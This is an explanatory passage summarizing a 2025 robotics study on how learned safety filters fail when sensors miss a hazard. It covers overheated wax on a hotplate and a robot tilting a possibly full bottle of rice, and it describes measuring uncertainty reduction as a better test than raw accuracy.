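The sensors may also miss a danger that the designer has defined. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With both an ordinary and an infrared camera, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials. A filter trained with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials, because slightly overheated wax looks much like wax at a safe temperature.

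A common accuracy test would have hidden the problem. A classifier that used only the ordinary images labelled 87% of them correctly, mostly because safe images were far more common. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. The ordinary images removed 22% of that uncertainty, and the infrared images removed 80%.

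In a second experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but the robot could not predict one from the images because they did not show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

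Kim and colleagues improved the camera-only systems in two ways. For the wax, they used infrared images during training to teach the model to detect visible signs of heat. For the rice, they adjusted the filter's threshold to account for the model's past prediction errors. Both changes made the robot safer and more cautious, but they were possible only because the researchers already knew that temperature and the contents of the bottle mattered. If a relevant quantity is missing from all the data, a learned model has no variable for it, so the model's uncertainty estimates cannot account for it.
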